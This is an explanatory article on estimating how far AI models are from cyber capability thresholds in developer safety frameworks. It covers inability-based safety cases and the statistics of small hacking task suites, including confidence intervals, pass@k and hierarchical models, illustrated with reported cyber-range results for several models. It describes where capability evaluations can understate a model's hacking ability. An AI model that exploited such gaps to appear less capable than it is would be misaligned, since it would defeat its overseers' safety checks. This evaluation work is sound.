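# Judging How Far an AI Model Is from a Cyber Capability Threshold When Test Scores Are Noisy

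## Written thresholds and test scores

A cyber capability threshold is a written description of the hacking ability at which an AI developer commits to stronger safeguards. Developers publish these descriptions in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle the most severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published a framework. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests the model's hacking ability and decides whether it has reached the threshold. OpenAI first placed a model at its highest cyber level in September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra.

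Cyber capability thresholds are written descriptions, while test results are scores, often from a few dozen tasks. Estimating a model's margin, meaning the distance between what it can do now and the threshold, therefore requires interpreting the scores in terms of the written description.

### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems whose owners have taken sensible precautions) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that would matter in a real operation. A model reaches the much higher Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but no human intervention, it can find previously unknown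 flaws (zero-days) of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out end to end, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold. It wants to prevent disasters that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

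This wording may change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the change a rewrite. But two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still gave the same two conditions for Critical.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level, Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to produce additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This level is defined by consequences, which depend on attackers and defenders as much as on the model. OpenAI's Critical level is instead a list of things a model can do, which a sufficiently ambitious test could in principle check one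 by one.

Both companies rely on words that have no units, such as "reasonably", "many" and "sufficient". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges the difficulty in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Several of its members' thresholds depend on whether a model gives an attacker "significant" or "material" help, and since nobody has defined those terms, each developer has to judge for itself. The members also don't agree on what counts as a well-protected target. A critique of OpenAI's document, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high, and objects that AI might massively boost human hackers well before it automates anything. Read literally, OpenAI's wording partly answers that objection, because it introduces automation with the word "including", which leaves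 room for other ways of removing a bottleneck. But it is hard to measure how far a model is from a threshold that depends on how one reads that word.

The cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no numerical score, and neither do those that the Frontier Model Forum reproduces from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta. Amazon's threshold covers material help to a moderately skilled attacker in discovering and exploiting new, high-value flaws. Anthropic's covers the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. Meta's comes closest to describing a test that could be run, the automated compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice, but it gives no pass mark. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes the risk of cyber offence in words.

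OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" come closest to numerical cutoffs. Each is a score on an automated test, set in advance, at which a model may have reached the High or Critical level. OpenAI gives no figures for these thresholds in the main text of its framework. It calls the automated tests proxies and bases its verdict on a holistic judgement of all the evidence. Google DeepMind sets lower alert thresholds that trigger a closer assessment, but it has not published cyber scores for them either.

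The Frontier Model Forum compares several ways to set a threshold. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more risk. A limit on risk itself, stated as a probability or a severity, would address what people care about, but nobody can estimate risk reliably. Most developers define their cyber thresholds by describing capabilities, because these are easier to assess than risk and more closely tied to it than computing power is.

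### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

Much of the numerical evidence comes from capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking tasks that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. A computer can grade the tasks because the model either finds the string or doesn't. A set of these tasks is called a task suite. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. It did not say what score would amount to High, and it first deployed a model it treated as High in February 2026.

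A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must chain many steps into a full attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has one called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts. Neither GPT-5.5 nor any earlier model had completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

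Some suites, such as FrontierCyber from the testing company Irregular, fit neither description neatly. FrontierCyber uses real systems and groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

An attempt is one independent run of a model at one task. The solve rate is the share of attempts that succeed, either at a single task or averaged over a suite. If a model succeeds in three of four attempts at one task and one of four at another, its solve rate over the pair is 50%. The solve rate differs from the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which testers write as pass@k. Irregular's 86 of 226, about 38%, is the share of challenges solved, and readers cannot treat it as a solve rate without knowing how many attempts the model had at each challenge.

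The token budget is the most text a model may read and write during one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop, so that it can run a command, see the result and try something else. A model with a larger budget or a better scaffold may solve tasks it would otherwise fail, so a solve rate measures the model together with its test conditions.

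A confidence interval is calculated so that, over many repetitions of the same experiment, it contains the true value a stated share of the time. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts give an observed rate of 20%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 3% to about 56%. A model that usually fails this cyber range and one that completes it half the time could both have produced that result.

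### Three inferences between a score and a verdict

That interval covers only one step between a test result and a verdict about a threshold, which is inferring the model's true solve rate on the suite from the attempts testers observed. The true rate is the one they would find if they could repeat the same tasks forever under the same conditions. Because chance is the only source of error in this step, statisticians can compute a standard error, the typical difference between an estimate and the true value, and shrink it by running more attempts. With a thousand runs of The Last Ones instead of ten, and the same 20% success rate, the uncertainty would fall to about 2.5 percentage points either way.

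Those thousand runs would be very weak evidence of how the model would do on another network. Inferring general hacking ability from a test suite is a different kind of inference, and the UK results for GPT-5.5 show how much the conclusion can depend on which tests are used. On the institute's expert-level tasks, the model averaged a 71.4% pass rate, the highest of the four models that Digital Watch lists. It completed one range in a fifth of its attempts and never completed the other. It is unclear which of these results best represents its general hacking ability.

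Part of the discrepancy arises because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. If a model had an independent 95% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, it would complete the whole attack in only about 19% of attempts. In real attempts, a model can often retry a failed step or find a way round it, but the calculation shows why success on isolated tasks is a poor guide to success on long ones, and why a modest improvement per step can turn rare completions into frequent ones.

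Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. The institute's ranges lack some of the defences of real networks, which would make them easier to attack. Public tasks may have leaked into a model's training data, so that a high score partly reflects memory. OpenAI worried that this had happened with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. It therefore built a replacement test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Scores may instead understate a model's ability if testers use a weaker scaffold than a determined attacker would. For that reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may eventually get a model to do.

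Testers can't calculate a standard error for the step from a test score to a written threshold, because they would have to draw tasks at random from all real hacking problems, and no list of those exists. They can, however, make the tests more like what the threshold describes. OpenAI based its verdict on Astra partly on expert-led work against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, in which the model found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. This is much closer to the wording of the Critical threshold than a capture-the-flag exercise is. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", so OpenAI still had to use judgement to generalize from a handful of targets.

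The remaining step is to infer harm from hacking ability, and Google DeepMind's level can't be applied without it. Expected harm is the damage each possible attack would do multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible attacks, and a model's skill is only one input. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind addresses this by modelling how much an AI system built on the model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks. Cheaper attacks would presumably be more frequent, but how much more frequent depends on who wants to attack, what they could already do and how quickly defenders adapt. Google DeepMind cites automated defence as a reason not to recommend even stricter security for models at this level.

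It is also unclear which attackers would benefit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most thresholds concern unskilled attackers, although skilled and well-funded groups could do the most damage and may gain less from the help. It does not settle how to weigh a little help to many novices against a lot of help to one capable group, and it lists how to infer risk from test performance among the questions that still need research. OpenAI's Critical level relies less on that inference because it describes abilities. Its High level still requires that inference, because whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks" depends on what was holding attackers back.

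A report that gives a solve rate with a confidence interval can therefore look more certain than it is. The interval is correct for what it covers, but it leaves out the two inferences that are usually the larger source of doubt.

### The inability argument

Developers can use test results to argue that a model is too weak to carry out attacks that would cause harm, which does not require them to predict harm from a score. This is called an inability argument, and it belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the plainest version of the inability argument for AI, that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm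 even if it tried. The paper offers this as a sketch and does not claim that it is sound.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) breaks the main claim, that a model lacks the capabilities for unacceptable cyber risk, into narrower claims that evidence can support. The developer first identifies risk models, which describe how someone might use the AI model to do serious damage. It then derives proxy tasks from each risk model to stand in for the harmful activity, choosing tasks it can safely run in a test. Finally, it fixes the evaluation settings, such as tools and budget, and connects the results to the main claim.

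The logic depends on the proxy tasks being easier than the real attack. Suppose any model that could break into a defended corporate network could also break into a simplified copy with no defenders. Then a model that fails on the copy can't break into the real network, and evaluators can conclude this without estimating how much harm a given solve rate implies.

The conclusion is sound only if all three inferences hold. First, the failures must reflect a low true solve rate rather than bad luck in a few attempts. Second, the proxy must actually be easier than the task it stands in for, for the model as well as for a human expert, and the model must have had at least the tools and budget that an attacker would give it. Third, the risk models must cover the ways serious harm could come about, because a model that fails on one route might still succeed on another that no one thought to test.

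The argument also works in only one direction. If a model succeeds at the proxy tasks, the developer loses its reason for believing that the model cannot carry out the real attack, but the success does not prove that it can. OpenAI was in roughly this position in early August 2026, when it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra. Some weeks later, it concluded that the model had reached that level.

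A verdict that a model is below a threshold is less vulnerable to error when the margin is large. Suppose a developer judges two models to be below the same threshold. One fails nearly every proxy task, including tasks far simpler than any real attack. The other solves most of them, occasionally completes a cyber range, and falls short only on the hardest tasks. If the developer had an unlucky sample, used a mediocre scaffold and misjudged the difficulty of the tasks, its verdict on the weaker model would probably still be right, but any one of these errors might be enough to make its verdict on the stronger model wrong. Only the sampling error has a known size, so the developer cannot calculate how much margin would cover the others and has to use judgement.

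The choice of proxy task also affects how large a margin a failure implies. Failure on a very easy task implies a comfortable margin, but improving models soon pass such tasks, which then can't support a claim of inability. Models will keep failing a task almost as hard as the real attack for longer, but each failure guarantees only a small margin. The margin must also last beyond the day of the test, because people keep building better scaffolds for a model after its release.

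## How uncertain a score from a small task suite is

Sampling error is the part of the uncertainty about the margin between a score and the threshold that testers can calculate. It arises because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and because a suite contains only a few of the tasks its designers could have written. The usual formula for error bars accounts poorly for both causes when a suite has a few dozen tasks and the model gets a handful of attempts at each.

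### The binomial model

The simplest case is a single task, such as a cyber range, that a model attempts n times. Suppose the model has the same probability p of success every time and no attempt affects another. The number of successes then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly s successes is

C(n, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the n attempts succeed. The observed solve rate, r = s/n, scatters around the true rate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For ten attempts and a true rate of one half, that is about 16 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many attempts.

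Testers don't know p, so they have to work back from r. The method that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The tester puts r in place of p in the standard error and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

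With enough data, this range contains the true rate about 95% of the time. It works well for large question-and-answer tests, where a score near 65% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

The standard-error interval works badly for a cyber range. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, which gives an interval from −5% to 45%, even though a solve rate can't be negative. If the model had failed all ten attempts, r and the standard error would both be 0, and the interval would shrink to a single point at 0, wrongly implying that the model can never succeed.

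Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with smaller tests.

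Those figures average over all possible solve rates, and the method is least accurate when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. A model with a true solve rate of 5% has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing all ten of its attempts. When it does, the interval contains only zero and misses the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 40% of the time. A developer arguing that its model can't carry out an attack will usually be working with rates this low.

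### Wilson and exact intervals

The formula goes wrong because it computes the standard error from the observed rate, which is itself a poor estimate. Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, computes it from each candidate true rate instead. A candidate p stays in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of *its* standard errors. For two successes in ten, a true rate of 5% has a standard error of 6.9 points, and the observed 20% is 2.2 standard errors away, so 5% is out. A true rate of 6% just gets in. Solving for the two end points, with z = 1.96, gives

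[ r + z²/2n ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

This interval is centred slightly closer to one half than r is, and its ends always stay between 0 and 1.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal curve, so statisticians call it exact. The lower end of a 95% interval is the success rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a result at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time.

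| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact (Clopper-Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 74% to 100% |

The exact interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is wider than the Wilson interval. In the example of a 5% true rate and ten attempts, the exact interval contains the true rate about 99% of the time and the Wilson interval contains it about 91% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and recommend Wilson's, which comes close to 95% on average over all true rates. That is sensible advice for ranking models. For a safety claim, the guarantee seems worth a few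 points of extra width, because an upper limit that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

They also recommend a Bayesian interval. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution describing which solve rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally plausible, the updated distribution after s successes in n attempts is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and its middle 95% is a credible interval. For two successes in ten, this interval runs from 6% to 52%, almost the same as Wilson's, but it has a different meaning. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the credible interval. Most people mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way.

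### When a model never succeeds

A run of failures has a simple rule of its own. If the true rate is p, a model fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with such a run, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Zero successes in 100 attempts therefore leave room for a true rate of up to 3%, and zero in 300 for one of up to 1%. With very few attempts the approximation runs a little high: for ten failures it gives 30%, while solving the equation gives 26%. (The table has 31% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for each end.)

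The same rule applies to successes. If a model succeeds n times out of n, its true failure rate may still be as high as about 3/n. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newer OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 of 12, which puts its true solve rate above about 78%. Twelve failures out of 12 would put a model's rate below about 22%. A dozen attempts per model can't measure either rate precisely, but they are plenty to show that the rates differ when one model always succeeds and the other always fails.

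Repeating a test doesn't correct an error that all the runs share. A mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy. If it affected every run alike, a thousand more runs would have reproduced the inflated rate with a narrower interval.

The lower the success rate a developer wants to rule out, the more failed runs it needs, but those runs may still be affordable. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run at about $50, so 300 runs at that price would cost $15,000. Failed runs probably cost more, since a failing model tends to continue until its budget runs out. But even several times that sum is small compared with the cost of designing and building a new range, which is why testers tend to have many attempts at few tasks.

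### Two sources of variance

Testing a model many times on a few tasks measures its performance on those tasks much more precisely than its performance on similar ones. Miller models this by treating the tasks in a suite as a random sample from an unlimited pool of similar tasks, each with its own true solve rate for a given model. The suite's score can differ from the average solve rate across the pool because the sample includes unusually easy or hard tasks, or because the model gets lucky or unlucky on the sampled tasks.

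The two errors are independent, so their variances (squared standard errors) add. For N tasks with k attempts at each,

variance of the mean score = (between-task variance) / N + (average within-task variance) / (N × k)

Between-task variance measures how much true solve rates differ from one task to another. Within-task variance measures how much single attempts at the same task vary by chance, and it equals x(1 − x) for a task with true solve rate x. Making more attempts per task raises k, which shrinks only the within-task term, so the between-task term can be reduced only by adding tasks.

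When each attempt is either a success or a failure, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is now the average solve rate over all tasks. How that total divides between them depends on how much the solve rate differs from task to task. If every task had the same solve rate, all the variance would be within tasks, and ten attempts at each of 50 tasks would give as precise a score as single attempts at 500 tasks. Repeated attempts would add no precision if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, because all the variance would then be between tasks.

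Miller considers an intermediate case in which true solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Between-task variance is then 1/12 and within-task variance is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller points out that putting every attempt into the binomial formula as a separate task breaks the formula's assumption of independent draws, since a model that has just solved a task is more likely than usual to solve it again. The correct procedure is to average the attempts at each task and then compute the standard error from the N averages.

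A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Setting it to zero makes repeated attempts at a task nearly identical, but this can move the within-task variance into the between-task variance, which more attempts can't reduce. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, a question that the model would have answered correctly 60% of the time becomes one that it always answers correctly, and one at 40% becomes one that it always gets wrong. The between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

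### A worked example: Gemini 2.0 Flash

Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 2.0 Flash shows how far apart the possible answers can be. The model is old and much weaker than current ones, but the study gives solve rates for individual tasks, which cyber test reports seldom do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports the model's results on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges: 2 trivial ones that checked instruction-following, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. The model could issue up to 30 commands per attempt and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16.5%).

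If all 1,270 attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.165 × 0.835/1,270), about 1 point, and the 95% interval would be 16.5% ± 2 points. If instead the model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, the study would contain only 50 independent results, and the interval would be about ± 10 points.

The per-task results show which extreme is nearer the truth. Gemini solved four easy tasks 40% to 50% of the time, four medium tasks 5%, 10%, 10% and 66% of the time, and one hard task 10% of the time. If we assume that it always solved the two trivial tasks, never solved the remaining 39, and had 25 attempts at every task, the between-task variance is about 0.056 and the average within-task variance is about 0.032. The 95% interval would be about ±8.2 points with one attempt per task and ±6.6 with 25, and unlimited attempts would narrow it by less than another 0.1 points.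 The normal approximation is rough with so many tasks at zero, but the proportions hold. Almost all of the benefit of repetition came in the first few attempts, and after that only new tasks could have made the score much more precise.

In the same calculation, the average solve rate with each task weighted equally is 9.6%, well below 16.5%. Both figures can be right only if the model made more attempts at the tasks it was good at, or if the per-task rates come from a subset of the runs. The team did use two scaffolds, its own and one from Pattern Labs, the company that supplied the challenges. Either way, dividing all successes by all attempts weights each task by how often the model tried it, regardless of how much the task matters. Averaging the solve rates of the tasks avoids this.

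Of the suite's 50 tasks, 18 are variants of the other 32, so it has fewer than 50 separate tasks. Six of the nine non-trivial tasks that Gemini solved involve finding or encrypting files without setting off detection software. They differ in which software is used and how much the model knew about it. A model that solves one of these tasks is more likely to solve the others. If each family of variants counted as a single result, the all-or-nothing interval would widen from ± 10 to about ± 13 points.

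For related questions, Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of results in the same family. This makes it larger when a model tends to pass or fail the questions in a family together. On a reading test called DROP, where many questions share a passage, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error. Test planning also has to account for related questions. As its title suggests, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) treats the number of separate sources behind a test's problems as something to plan for, in addition to the number of problems.

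The first version of the Gemini study reported 12 of 50 challenges solved, including 6 of 8 easy ones and none of the 12 hard ones. A later version reported 11 of 50, including 4 of 8 easy and 1 of 12 hard. The most likely reason is a counting error rather than a change in the runs. The first version's own table lists four easy, four medium and one hard task as solved, which makes 11 with the two trivial tasks, and its text gives a 50% success rate on easy tasks, which matches 4 of 8. The 12 may have come from counting the two trivial tasks twice, once under their own heading and once as easy, and missing the hard one.

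The correction barely changes the overall score, but it matters more for a claim about inability. Solving none of the twelve hard tasks is statistically close to solving one, even though the first sounds like a finding about what the model can't do and the second like an early sign that it can. If we treat the twelve tasks as a random draw of hard tasks, zero solved is compatible with a model that can solve up to about 22% of such tasks, and one solved is compatible with a model that can solve anywhere from 0.2% to 38%.

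The one success on a hard task also depended on how many attempts the team made. Gemini solved that task in 10% of attempts, so a team that stopped after five would have recorded it as unsolved 59% of the time.

### Hierarchical models

The formulas so far treat tasks as either interchangeable or unrelated. A hierarchical model lies between the two. It gives each task its own true solve rate but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, whose average and spread the tester estimates from the whole suite. Each task's estimated solve rate then depends on the results of its own attempts and those of the other tasks.

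Partial pooling estimates each task's solve rate from both its own results and those of the whole suite, so that testers don't read too much into a few attempts. Suppose the suite's results suggest that solve rates follow a Beta(1, 4) distribution, which has an average of 20%. Using this distribution is equivalent to having already seen one success in five attempts at each task. A task with no successes in five new attempts then gets an estimate of (1 + 0)/(5 + 5), or 10%, instead of zero. A task with five successes in five attempts gets 60% instead of 100%. With 50 successes in 50 attempts, the estimate would be 93%, because the 50 real attempts outweigh the five assumed ones.

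The UK AI Security Institute has its own framework of this kind, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for tests with a nested structure, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within domains, and for advanced systems that are expensive to test. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same approach to reduce the noise from tasks with few questions when comparing models across several tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies it to a single fixed system with few attempts per task, which is close to the situation of a developer testing one model before release.

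There is evidence that modelling the groups is worth the added complexity. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, a Bayesian model that included the groups was the only method whose intervals contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, were still unreliable in small tests because they too depend on the central limit theorem.

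Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect one task to be harder than another. If a suite has many easy tasks and a few very hard ones, a naive pooling model would pull the estimated solve rates for the hard tasks up towards those for the easy ones, making the AI look closer to the capability threshold than it is. Testers can prevent this by including information about task difficulty in the model, but then the estimates depend on how good that information is. With only a few tasks, it is also hard to estimate how much solve rates vary, so the results depend heavily on the prior.

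Some people prefer not to use priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a statistics package whose designers chose non-Bayesian methods overall but concede that one of their recommended intervals supports the Bayesian side. They think the dispute matters less than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty. That is surely right for a solve count on a single task, because the Wilson and Bayesian intervals hardly differ. The choice matters more for nested data, where there are few simple alternatives.

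### Comparing counts on The Last Ones

Developers often want to know whether a new model is closer to the threshold than the last one, but small counts are even less informative about differences between models than about the level of any one model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to solve The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, succeeded in 6 of 10.

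The observed success rate doubled from three in ten to six in ten, but chance could easily have produced that difference. Fisher's exact test assumes that the two checkpoints are equally good, so the nine successes fall at random among the twenty attempts. Of the 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeed, 62,120 give a split between the checkpoints at least as uneven as three and six. That is 37% (p = 0.37), far above the conventional 5% cutoff for significance.

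A p-value of 0.37 doesn't mean that the checkpoints are equal, and Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is conservative, especially in small samples. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every rate as equally plausible for both checkpoints gives about a 90% probability that the newer one has the higher true rate. But the difference could be anything from roughly a 10-point fall to a 60-point rise. The institute would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

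A real improvement is more likely than these twenty attempts alone suggest, because the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before. For GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch both reported 2 of 10, while the institute's later post gives 3 of 10. The one extra success makes little difference, because neither figure distinguishes GPT-5.5 from the first Mythos Preview checkpoint.

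Counting steps yields more information than counting completed attacks, because it distinguishes a run that failed near the end from one that hardly started. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. But steps within an attempt aren't independent, since a model that gets stuck at step 12 also misses the 20 that follow. The sample size for calculating an error bar is therefore still ten attempts, not 320 steps.

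Comparisons over a whole suite are more precise when both models are tested on the same tasks. The tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and compute the standard error from the differences. Subtracting cancels out whatever makes a task hard for both models, so the gain in precision is larger when their scores are more strongly correlated across tasks. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference.

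Even so, a suite of 50 tasks can reliably detect only large differences between two models. Under Miller's illustrative assumptions, with solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that same correlation, the difference must be at least about 26 points with one attempt per task, or about 12 points with 25 attempts per task. A new model could therefore move a good part of the way towards a threshold without the suite reliably detecting the change.

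### Hand-picked tasks

All the intervals that cover variation between tasks rest on Miller's assumption that the tasks were drawn at random from a larger stock. No cyber suite meets this assumption, because designers write tasks they know how to build and grade, or buy them from a supplier, and drop the ones that break. Miller calls the larger stock hypothetical and unseen, and a critic can fairly object that a sample from a population that doesn't exist has no sampling error, which would make an interval over tasks meaningless.

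A tester can make a narrower claim by treating the tasks as fixed and reporting an interval for the suite alone. That interval has no between-task term and reflects only chance variation between attempts, so the tester doesn't need to assume anything about where the tasks came from. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the per-task rates give an interval of about ± 1 point for the suite alone, compared with ± 6.6 points for tasks of the same kind in general.

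The narrow interval is valid, but no developer has promised to strengthen its safeguards when a model can solve 50 particular challenges.

The wider interval is still useful as a sensitivity check. It shows how much the score would typically have moved if the designers had chosen other tasks that varied as much as these do. It can't correct for bias in how they chose the tasks. If they avoided a type of attack because it is hard to grade, the score and the interval around it may be too high or too low by an unknown amount. So the interval is better understood as a minimum for the uncertainty about hacking ability in general.

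The UK institute takes this middle course in its work on the length of tasks that models can complete. It calculates error bars by resampling both tasks and runs 1,000 times and measuring how much the estimate varies. It then states that its claim covers only tasks "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite". It also warns that its estimates for long tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

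Mythos Preview solved all six tasks at every attempt. Resampling can't produce a failure from data that contain none, so resampling those six tasks alone would suggest perfect reliability. But if we apply the zero-success rule to failures instead, six solved out of six is also compatible with a model that solves only about 61% of tasks of that length, assuming the six are typical.

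## One attempt or many: pass@1, pass@k and "solved at least once"

The same set of attempts can produce very different scores, depending on whether testers count successful attempts or solved tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Sol's success rate was more than three times as high, but the two models score the same if testers count only whether each completed it at least once.

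The share of attempts that succeed estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt works. "Solved at least once" is a rough estimate of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works, where k is the number of attempts the testers happened to make. Pass@1 is the relevant measure for an attacker who gets only one try, while pass@k is relevant for one who can fail often with little consequence.

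### Calculating pass@k

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a task 5% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but its pass@30 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Testers don't know p, and putting the observed solve rate in its place gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed an estimator without this bias:

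1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts the model made at the task, c is the number that succeeded, and k is the number of attempts the tester wants to know about, which can't exceed n. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of choices that contain no success. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the simple formula gives 67%. For a whole suite, testers average the estimates over its tasks.

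The simple formula is biased because pass@k rises steeply when p is small and then flattens out, so an observed rate that is too low by chance lowers the result more than an equally large error upwards raises it. With a true solve rate of 5% and ten attempts, the true pass@10 is 40%. Over many repeats of the experiment, the simple formula would average 28%, while the estimator from Chen and colleagues would average 40%.

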